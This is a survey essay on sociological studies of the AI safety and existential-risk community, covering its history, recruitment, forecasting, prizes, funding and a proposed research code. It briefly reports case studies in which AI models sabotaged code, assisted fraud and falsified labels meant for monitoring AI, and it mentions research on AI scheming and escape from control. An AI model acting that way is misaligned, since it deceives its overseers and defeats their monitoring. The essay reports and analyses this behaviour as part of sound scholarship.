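# Sociological studies and critiques of the AI safety and existential-risk community

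## Who is being studied, and the concepts used to study them

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans at most intellectual tasks. Some people in the field think AGI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which they call an existential risk. Few outsiders listened to them for most of two decades, but they now advise governments, work on teams inside the largest AI companies and demonstrate outside those companies' offices. Since about 2020, sociologists, anthropologists, historians and media scholars have studied them much as they would any other group that claims special knowledge.

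The community's boundaries are hard to define. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier compared membership to being a progressive or a conservative. People belong by sharing certain worries rather than by enrolling, so Frazier thought a precise definition impossible. It is easier to begin with the groups that make up the community.

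### The groups

The rationalists are the oldest of them, a network that grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong. They try to reason clearly and to correct for known cognitive biases, and they took AGI seriously long before most computer scientists did. Effective altruists overlap with them but started elsewhere, in Oxford philosophy circles, with the aim of using evidence and calculation to find where money or work does the most good. At first that meant improving and lengthening the lives of people in extreme poverty. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, traces the step from there to AI. Leading effective altruists came to hold that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now, a view they call longtermism. Extinction would remove all those people at a stroke, so preventing it moved up the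 list, and by 2019 rogue AI stood at the top. The movement's richest foundation, Open Philanthropy, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. (It also funds Justen's employer.)

Scholars of existential risk work mostly in universities and study extinction from any cause, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Technical safety researchers try to understand what happens inside an AI model (interpretability), test it for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or train it to pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment). Some work at universities, some at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and others on the safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three companies build the systems that worry the researchers. Policy organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI work on rules for governments and companies, and protest groups such as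 PauseAI hold public demonstrations.

Members of several of these groups met at a picnic in San Francisco on a Sunday in autumn 2026. According to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), a community organiser chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a couple of dozen people came from start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist organisations. A researcher at a software company called safety an engineering problem. A man who had spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI strongly disagreed and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

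Two neighbouring camps are AI ethics and effective accelerationism. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Its members share the safety community's distrust of unregulated AI companies, but many resent the attention that speculative dangers receive. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts on both sides, one of whom complained that even at a conference meant to bring the two together "the safety groups have money and presence". Effective accelerationists oppose the safety community outright. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) explains that they want companies to advance AI as fast as possible, and that they play down their critics' safety concerns.

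### An outline history

The community grew out of the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. Nick Bostrom, later a philosopher at Oxford, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, were also on the list. They were enthusiastic about such technology. Justen quotes Yudkowsky around 1998 wanting to reach the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, as fast as possible. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2001 he was writing about how to make such a machine benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

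Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging in 2009, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. The fear of AGI and the ambition to build it were closely linked in these years. At a party after a conference in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks.

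In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on why a machine far more intelligent than people might escape human control. It became a best-seller and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Large grants soon followed. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had sharply criticized Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but in 2016 the foundation made the risks of advanced AI an official funding area. In 2021 seven senior people left OpenAI, reportedly because they did not trust its leaders on safety, and founded Anthropic.

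The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, ending the Future Fund, which had funded longtermist projects for less than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. The press became more receptive to organisations that had been warning about AI for years, and in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, also supported the cause. But among the older institutions, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI turned from technical research to advocacy.

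By September 2026 the argument had reached the US national news. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio reported that Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slowdown.

### How many people

The most detailed count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is based on ordinary and AI-assisted web searches for organisations, visits to their websites, and estimates of how many people at each worked on safety. The total for September 2025 was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's total for 2022 was 400.

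Commenters pointed out flaws in the count, and the author conceded several. The method counts staff at known safety organisations, so it misses a university researcher who does the same work without the label. It also overcounts. An employee of a Cambridge institute with 25 people on the list thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged there, and Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, treats 1,100 as a likely undercount and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks. The two figures are compatible, since the first covers dedicated organisations and the second a wider group. The detailed count is also more than a year old, and technical staff had been growing by about 21 per cent a year.

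AI companies seem to employ few safety staff relative to the rest of their workforce. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. In published research, however, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent and overtook that of ethics, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a content analysis of six years of papers.

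The 2025 count includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which Justen places in the AI ethics camp. Whether they belong in the count depends on what AI safety is, and members of the community disagree about that.

### Four concepts

Scholars have brought several ready-made ideas to this community. "Epistemic", which occurs in two of them, means having to do with knowledge.

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Haas was interested in cases such as whaling and the ozone layer, in which officials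 who cannot judge a technical danger themselves turn to specialists and give them responsibility. Specialists who gain posts in the administration build their outlook into it.

Paul Christiano's career follows that path closely. He posted prolifically on LessWrong, worked at OpenAI and founded a research non-profit, and by 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The concept fits less well in other respects. Haas required *recognised* expertise, and until quite recently most academics regarded this community as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Haas also required a common policy project, which is hard to find among people who disagree about whether to build AGI carefully or to stop.

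An epistemic culture is the set of practices, tools and habits by which a group produces and certifies knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in the 1990s from fieldwork in high-energy physics and molecular biology laboratories, which established facts in very different ways. Her term refers to how people come to count something as known, while Haas's refers to people and their influence on governments. The admission rule of the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, illustrates such a culture. To join, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and according to Transformer, the moderators do not regard a professional job in alignment as enough. The rule gives reputation on the forum the role that a job and a publication record would have in most sciences.

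Boundary work is what members of a field do and say to mark who belongs to it and who does not. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term in 1983 to describe how scientists set themselves apart from non-scientists, often with money or authority at stake. In AI safety, much of it happens through definitions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) begin with a simple definition, on which a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. An attempt to fix a biased hiring program would qualify. But they argue that researchers and organisations in the field tend to describe its goal as averting catastrophe from future systems, a description that excludes work like this.

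Members also divide the community into camps. The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* separates those who would "race to superintelligence safely" from those who would not race. It describes the racers as wanting their own "in-group" to get there first, a description that a safety researcher at Anthropic would be unlikely to use.

A boundary object is something that different communities can share without agreeing on its meaning. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, applies the term to the word "safety". The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination among the dangers to be reduced, while California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. An AI model could be safe by either standard and unsafe by the other. The loose word lets people cooperate who would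 disagree over a strict definition, whereas boundary work sharpens their differences.

The last of the four concepts is the sociotechnical imaginary, a publicly held vision of a desirable or feared future, tied to a technology, that guides institutions. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 to explain why the United States and South Korea had such different attitudes to nuclear power. Wang, drawing on a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, finds such a vision at the centre of AI safety, in which the same machine could bring utopia or ruin. Yudkowsky kept to this vision when he changed his mind between 1998 and 2001. He still saw the stakes as cosmic and changed only the outcome he expected. The vision's influence on institutions was visible at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where much of the agenda concerned existential risk. Kamala Harris,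 then US vice-president, pushed back there by asking whether a deepfake in the hands of an abusive partner is not "existential" for the woman he threatens.

### Describing, explaining and refuting

None of these concepts shows whether the community is right about AI. A critique may describe a group, explain why its members hold their beliefs, or argue that those beliefs are false, and each task needs different evidence.

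*Whose Safety?* is a descriptive study of whose harms the AI safety field examines. Its researchers stated in advance which results would count against their expectations, then found that none of 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is a serious finding, but it isn't evidence about extinction risk, because a field can neglect harms to these communities and still be right about the danger it does study.

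A paper quoted by Transformer tries to explain why researchers might see evidence of "scheming", the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals its developers did not intend. It compares research on scheming with the ape-language experiments of about fifty years ago, and warns that a small, tight-knit group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into odd behaviour. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, dispute the belief in an AI takeover rather than explaining why people hold it. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of their view, future AI systems will be tools that people control and will not pursue goals of their own.

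It is a genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it. Many prominent safety researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field. That is sociologically interesting, but it has no bearing on whether people can control a machine smarter than they are.

The origin of a belief does matter, though, when someone offers the belief itself as evidence, such as by arguing that you should be worried because the specialists are. How much their worry should change an outsider's estimate depends on the probability that they would be worried if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would be worried if it were not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider starts by giving the danger a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If specialists would be worried nine times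 in ten when the danger is real and three times in ten when it is not, the ratio is 3, and the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Now suppose that only worried people enter the specialism, so that specialists would be worried nine times in ten either way. The ratio is then 1, and the outsider should stay at 20 per cent. Showing that selection produced a belief can therefore cancel its weight as testimony, but it cannot lower the estimate below its starting point, and it does not affect any argument or experiment that the specialists can offer for others to check.

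This kind of selection clearly occurs in AI safety, where people often join because they are already alarmed. It explains less about Hinton and Bengio, who were prominent in mainstream AI research before they backed the cause, so their alarm should count for more.

Financial interests are harder to interpret because they favour different views. A researcher who lives on grants from a foundation that fears AI has a reason to share the fear. Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, who calls the fears overblown, also have a financial stake in the answer. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that, inside the company, claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides, so a warning that comes out of OpenAI is better evidence than a promise. But one of the picnickers whom Marketplace interviewed had turned down a job at Amazon at nearly $200,000 a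 year for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay, and income cannot explain his opinion, even if selection can. Funding is also a poor explanation for the conclusions of Transformer's article on insularity, which criticises the circle around Coefficient Giving, Transformer's own main funder.

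## How the community recruits and produces knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who worked together at Princeton, applied the ideas of epistemic community and epistemic culture to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Field-building is the deliberate work of recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to create a research field. The researchers asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices had built the AI safety community and kept it going. They argue that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, have merged into one epistemic community.

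They use the term to mean a community with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. This definition is looser than Haas's because it doesn't require recognised expertise or a common policy project.

The researchers examined four places where the community does its work: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where they were colleagues, described the study as one of two linked projects, the other on how people in alignment work.

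Ahmed's team began its study in 2022, while Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away a cryptocurrency fortune through the FTX Future Fund. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said she had come across the community as a graduate student at Berkeley and thought it tightly knit but outside the mainstream. She expected the new money to change that. She said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that the team started from the Future Fund when looking for people doing safety work. This may have biased the study towards finding a connected community, because people who share a funder are more likely to know one another than people picked at random from a field.

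The paper opens with an imagined computer science student at an American university who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. A technology company then hires the student to build large language models. In the evenings the student reads forum papers about making them safer, and eventually realises that the community behind these decisions is also influencing companies, universities, the press and governments. The paper presents this as an approximation of a real path. The example can illustrate how the steps connect, but it can't show how many people follow them.

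### Forums and career advice

Ahmed told Overthink that the people her team noticed had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They had also read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and two by Oxford philosophers who helped found effective altruism, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Someone who knows these books can follow and join forum discussions. Members also post research on the forums without formal review, and others quickly build on it.

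Career advice helps move people who are interested in AI safety into jobs. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by importance, tractability (whether more work would help) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). According to Ahmed, the site used to argue that safety was the better choice because everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk. Ahmed objects that safety now has too much funding to count as neglected. The site's job board lists posts at OpenAI and Anthropic and, more recently, at Microsoft and in the British government. A reader who trusts the site will also take a listing as a judgement that the job would help prevent a catastrophe.

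*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post story carried by Anchorage Daily News, describes students following this route through campus clubs that teach machine learning and help members find jobs at AI start-ups and safety non-profits. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organise Stanford's group, went on to a master's degree in computer science after graduating. Ahmed says her team's work partly inspired the story, so it is not independent support for the study. In *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a forum discussion of the story, an Open Philanthropy employee defended the foundation's grants to such groups and said it was encouraging that students were engaging seriously with neglected dangers.

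Other recruits come by personal invitation. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is a visitor's account of a non-profit known for unusually theoretical work. A physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had invited the visitor. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has started paying for online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it has funded 30 projects since 2025, some by creators who mostly post about other things.

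Members disagree about how well this works. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post, warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts, notice that they are confused, and still come away believing the conclusions. If that is common, their worry about AI is weak evidence that the risk is real. *Now what?* criticises what it calls the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", that anyone who brings in two more people like themselves has doubled their impact. If everyone reasoned that way, nobody would do the research. But recruiters do not seem to have the most prestige. *AI safety undervalues founders* complains that the culture admires original research, which rationalists call "wizard power", more than the "king power" of raising and directing an army of researchers.

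Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users agree to play down a project's connection to effective altruism, whereas industries such as tobacco have to disclose the research they fund. She gave no figure for how often this happens. Where it does, students can't properly judge a group's advice because they don't know who is behind it.

### Forecasting

Forecasting turns an argument about the future into a dated probability. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), written from outside the community, called it a common feature of AI safety research. In September 2022 the Future Fund published forecasts that gave a 20 per cent chance that someone would develop AGI by the start of 2043 and a 60 per cent chance by the start of 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund gave a 15 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or drastically curtail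 its future.

These figures imply that the fund puts the chance of AGI by 2070 between 20 and 60 per cent. Multiplying that by 15 per cent gives a risk of 3 to 9 per cent. A donor who accepts these numbers can compare them with the risk from pandemics, and a student can use them to choose a career. People are especially likely to join when the predicted date is early, because they have little time to do anything else first.

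Judging when such a forecast deserves belief is much harder. Forecasters earn trust by tracking how accurate their predictions are, which they can soon do for next year's elections but not for 2100. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, listed the effectiveness of long-range AI forecasting as an open question. Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, told another forum user that most people with that experience have far less faith in the long-range predictions of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter questions. The community therefore bases its confidence in forecasts it can't check on forecasts it can, and some of its own specialists object.

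Ahmed asked on Overthink what people who expected either utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when the time was up. This is a fair test of those people, but it doesn't apply to the Future Fund's forecast of only a 20% chance of AGI by 2043.

### Research papers

Researchers can use papers to recruit as well as to report results. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers mathematicians a set of open problems as "entry points" to the field and lists two mentoring schemes for newcomers (MATS and SPAR), institutes with fellowships, and funders, including Coefficient Giving. It also directs readers to a collection of computer-checked proofs. The checking program accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, whereas the Alignment Forum requires newcomers to win its members' trust.

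Ahmed stresses the unreviewed papers on the forums, but the field also has a large reviewed literature. *Whose Safety?* found that 97.1 per cent of the safety papers it counted appeared at conferences and journals for machine learning and language processing. Interpretability accounted for 34.9 per cent of the papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) for 19.3 per cent, and training models to behave as intended for 18.2 per cent. Automated measurements were used in 93.8 per cent of the safety papers, compared with 68.5 per cent of ethics papers. Those venues evidently favour results that researchers can compute from a model, and seldom require studies of the people who use it.

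Catastrophic risk is almost absent from these papers, which seems to count against the thesis of a merged community. Many of the researchers may fear a catastrophe but leave it out because reviewers want measurements. Or they may never have shared the fear, and work on red-teaming because it is an interesting technical problem. If the first explanation is right, the community has spread into mainstream computer science, whereas if the second is right, only the label "AI safety" has. Interviews with the researchers could show which is right, but a count of topics can't.

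### Prize competitions

The Future Fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of its forecast probabilities past a set threshold, for example by lowering the 15 per cent risk to 7 per cent or raising it to 35. According to *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), entries could also win by informing a panel of superforecasters. Entrants had to publish their work, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong or the Alignment Forum was enough. The contest thus combined the other three sites, because the question came from a forecast, entrants could post their answers on the forums, and the answers were research.

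The Worldview Prize recruited outsiders by paying them to study the community's central question, but it is less clear what the prize certified. Prizes are common in the rest of AI. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) cites a 2004 race for self-driving vehicles, the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings and more than 300 contests on the website Kaggle. Those contests have measurable results, such as whether a car finishes the course or how accurate a prediction is. The Worldview Prize was for changing the funder's opinion. This at least invited disagreement, and one entry, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, questioned the value of the whole exercise. But entrants still had to persuade judges chosen by the funder, on a question with no answer yet.

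FTX collapsed about seven weeks after the announcement. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* was puzzled by one of the winning essays, which argued that financial markets were not pricing in near-term AGI. The reader thought this was already well known and asked what the judges had learned from it.

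Unlike some other safety prizes, the Inverse Scaling Prize, whose winners Sam Bowman helped to announce, asked for entries that anyone with the models can check. These were tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. Oliver Z, an organiser at the Center for AI Safety, listed competitions, along with workshops and fellowships, as field-building projects. In 2026, *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* announced about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge. Winners may also be offered further funded work, so the contest still serves as a way to recruit people.

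### Influence and critics

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that members now work in so many companies, universities and policy organisations that their ideas will keep reaching the public debate whatever happens to any one funder. The community survived an early test of this when the Future Fund collapsed. Ahmed told Hendrix that her team had considered in advance whether the study would still be useful if everyone had dispersed by 2023, but by 2024 the community was bigger than ever. She believes that its warnings took up time governments could have spent on problems with solutions ready to try. Frazier found a more modest influence in the US Senate, where a 2024 roadmap mainly about innovation also had a section on safeguarding against risks.

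The imagined student builds language models for a living and reads about safety after work, which raises another question about influence. *What just happened?*, an essay from inside the community, argues that alignment researchers did much to help the three leading companies advance, and that the distinction between making AI safe and making it more capable has lost most of its meaning. Critics outside the community often make the same argument.

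The study largely leaves out AI ethics, the field many of the critics come from, and Ahmed has said that she never saw the sense in treating ethics and safety as opposites. On Overthink she cited the computer scientist Deborah Raji, who warns against assuming that an AI system does what its makers say it does. People who call a system terrifyingly powerful may be advertising it. Ahmed also said that computer scientists complain that safety research is too abstract. Engineers can make an aeroplane safe because they know what it is for and where it will fly, and the same methods would work for particular AI systems in use.

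The charge of speculation was stronger in 2022 than it is now. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published four case studies based on experiments with existing systems, in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. The studies do not weaken the charge of insularity, because a company that sells such models ran them and published them on its own site.

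The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* for papers on power that had struggled to get published. One of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative or too ready to generalise about people, and that the editors wanted to push back against this. The editors may have been right about those reviewers, but whether a diverse set of people forms one community is a question of generalisation, so a sceptical reviewer would have been useful.

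### Have the groups merged?

Most of the four practices would not look strange in another young field. Critics of AI have built communities in much the same way. Stanford Critical AI Group's *Stanford, are you awake?* invites everyone from undergraduates to professors to join a community with its own working groups. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its authors felt alienated among computer scientists, found mentors with similar experiences, and joined a circle of critical scholars at Stanford, where one of them led a reading group. They wanted peers who would take their concerns seriously. Ahmed found the same wish among people in AI safety. Some wore effective-altruist merchandise while telling her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

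The community seems unusual in combining long-range forecasts, career advice that ranks jobs by their effect on humanity, and a few funders who pay for much of the training and research. A student who accepts these forecasts can find a career, a mentor and a grant among people who also accept them. Few other fields have a school of thought that can support a newcomer at every step.

The claim that the groups merged is stronger, and evidence could count against it. If the groups were still separate, people would use one or two of the sites and ignore the rest, they would disagree about what counts as good evidence, and money from one group would go to people who did not share its values. Ahmed reports some of this herself. Not all her interviewees were effective altruists or longtermists. Computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and,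 by her account, saw it as just another grant. She takes this as a sign that the community's boundary was opening. But the study defines the community's members as sharing values, so these professors belong to the funding network and not to the community.

Other outsiders have defined the community's boundaries differently. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats ethics and safety as one cause, and lists the AI Now Institute beside the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong as one of many hubs in a wider culture that also includes accelerationists, who share the forum's interest in explosive AI progress and want more such progress. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) found 17 experts from inside the field more divided than an outsider might expect.

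Disagreement alone does not refute the thesis, because people can share methods and still disagree about conclusions. The case for a merger is strongest for a core group around 2022 who read the same books, posted on the same forums and applied to the same funders, and much weaker for everyone who now works under the name of AI safety. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of extinction, but also Narayanan, who disputes the danger of an AI takeover, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found much safety work unrelated to existential risk.

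The field's institutions have also changed. *AI Development for the Public Interest* reported that the field had no independent conference in 2021 and relied on workshops at larger meetings. It now has at least one, on mathematical approaches to alignment. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years and that safety has become a very popular subject in university departments. A student today could learn about AI safety from a professor and join a company's safety team without posting on LessWrong.

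Companies certify research through internal review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers before release, mostly out of concern for appearances. Researchers avoided projects they expected to be blocked. The older network is still active. Arb Research published a 2025 survey of the field that begins with the companies' safety teams. Coefficient Giving funded the survey, and Arb posted it on a forum and asked readers to point out mistakes in the comments.

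### A proposed code of research norms

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules that would make safety claims easier for outsiders to check. Navaie, at Lancaster University, argues that the norms of mainstream AI research are too weak for alignment, and borrows stricter ones from safety engineering and open science. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something and judge it by its average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when an attacker or the system itself is working against the test. A success rate of 99.9 per cent is little evidence of safety if the remaining 0.1 per cent includes a catastrophe.

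Navaie looks for gaps in five areas: worst-case testing, openness, independent verification, the treatment of uncertainty, and incentives for criticism. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers for one marker for each area. Nine papers discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. Only one met the standard for openness, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim.

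Navaie's pilot found no independent checks in ten papers. The sample is small, but if the papers are typical and Navaie coded them correctly, such checks are unlikely to be common in alignment research. With the formula Navaie uses, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for zero cases out of *n* is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For ten papers that gives 27.8 per cent. The pilot has no comparison group, however, and Navaie says that replications are uncommon in mainstream AI too. It shows that alignment research falls short of the proposed standard, but not whether it does worse than neighbouring fields.

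The code has eight principles. Researchers should register their plans in advance, publish failures as well as successes, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and have an independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. They should also keep a list of what they don't know. The requirements increase across four tiers. Exploratory ideas, in the lowest tier, mainly need a clear label, while claims used to justify releasing a system, in the highest, must meet every requirement.

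Full openness could help someone misuse a model, so Navaie adds four levels of disclosure. A researcher may publish everything, publish with parts removed, share sensitive material only with vetted checkers, or delay release. A committee with an outside member must approve each restriction, sign the decision by name, and set a date or condition for reviewing it. Without this step, a laboratory could call any inconvenient result dangerous and keep it private.

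Two coders who applied the scoring scheme to eight papers agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). So people can use the scheme consistently, but nobody has yet shown that following it makes research more reliable. The proposal does not yet meet its own standard, because Navaie coded the ten-paper pilot alone. A study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is under way.

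The funding rule would address part of Ahmed's complaint about hidden ties, and outside verification would give readers some reason to trust a result without trusting the people who produced it. But the code would not affect who joins the field. A campus club could keep recruiting with the same books and funders even if every paper its graduates later wrote complied with all eight principles.

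## How philanthropists came to fund AI safety

AI safety's campus clubs, mentoring schemes and new research groups need money before they have results, and most of it now comes from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation mainly gives away the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticised the field's oldest organisation before becoming one of the field's most important backers.

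*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) treats this change of mind as part of the wider question of how effective altruists decide that a cause deserves money. Philosophers had argued about the movement's ethics for years, but few researchers had studied how its members choose what to fund.

### Three causes compared

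The three researchers began with separate studies. Vanderslott interviewed 55 scientists, officials and charity workers about neglected tropical diseases such as leprosy and dengue fever. Stephens interviewed 76 people involved in cultured meat, which is meat grown from animal cells. Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. For the joint paper, they added 15 interviews on AI safety, 20 on cultured meat and five on tropical diseases.

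The comparison is useful because the evidence gets scarcer from one cause to the next. Researchers can test deworming pills in trials, companies have sold only small quantities of cultured meat, and AI safety is largely about machines that nobody has built yet.

Taillandier collected the original 46 AI interviews for a political history of transhumanism, so they probably over-represent people close to the field's transhumanist roots. They also predate ChatGPT and the largest grants.

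### How a moral view becomes a grant

Taillandier and colleagues describe what effective altruists do as "philanthropic metric work", by which they mean producing rankings, categories and estimates that let donors compare charities that do different things. A donor who believes that everyone's welfare counts equally still needs an estimate of the welfare gained per dollar to choose between buying bed nets and deworming pills.

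The person who makes an estimate also decides what to count. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, assessed research on tropical diseases for the charity Giving What We Can. Specialists had labeled these diseases "neglected" to distinguish them from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, which attracted more money. Dalton included those three because they too were short of funds compared with other diseases. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases.

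Dalton's assessment relied on the same criteria that 80,000 Hours uses to rank problems: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective altruists often treat them as three factors to multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Importance, tractability and neglectedness are defined so that multiplying them gives the good done per dollar. Neglectedness matters because a million dollars adds 1 per cent to a field that has $100 million, but only 0.1 per cent to one that has $1 billion.

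Longtermism makes the first factor enormous. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a grant cuts the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. The grant saves an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. If a malaria charity saves one life for every $5,000, then $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Spending the same $1 billion on preventing extinction would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by more than one in 50 billion.

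No donor can tell whether a grant reduces the risk by one in 50 billion, leaves it unchanged or slightly increases it. The same multiplication applies to increases, so a grant that raised the risk by one in 100 million would mean 100 million fewer expected lives. One interviewee, who gave mostly to a malaria charity, doubted that expected value works at this scale because the figures are "kind of like magic numbers".

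### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky worked at a hedge fund before co-founding GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think Yudkowsky's institute, which later became MIRI, was a strong opportunity for a donor.

Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see them. The institute hoped to find a formal argument that a superintelligent machine would have benevolent goals. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked such an argument, Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when people can't try them out and adjust. He thought it safer to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which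 scores possible routes and displays the best one but lets the user decide whether to take it. An "agent" would act on its own plan. The institute seemed to assume, without much argument, that AGI would have to be an agent.

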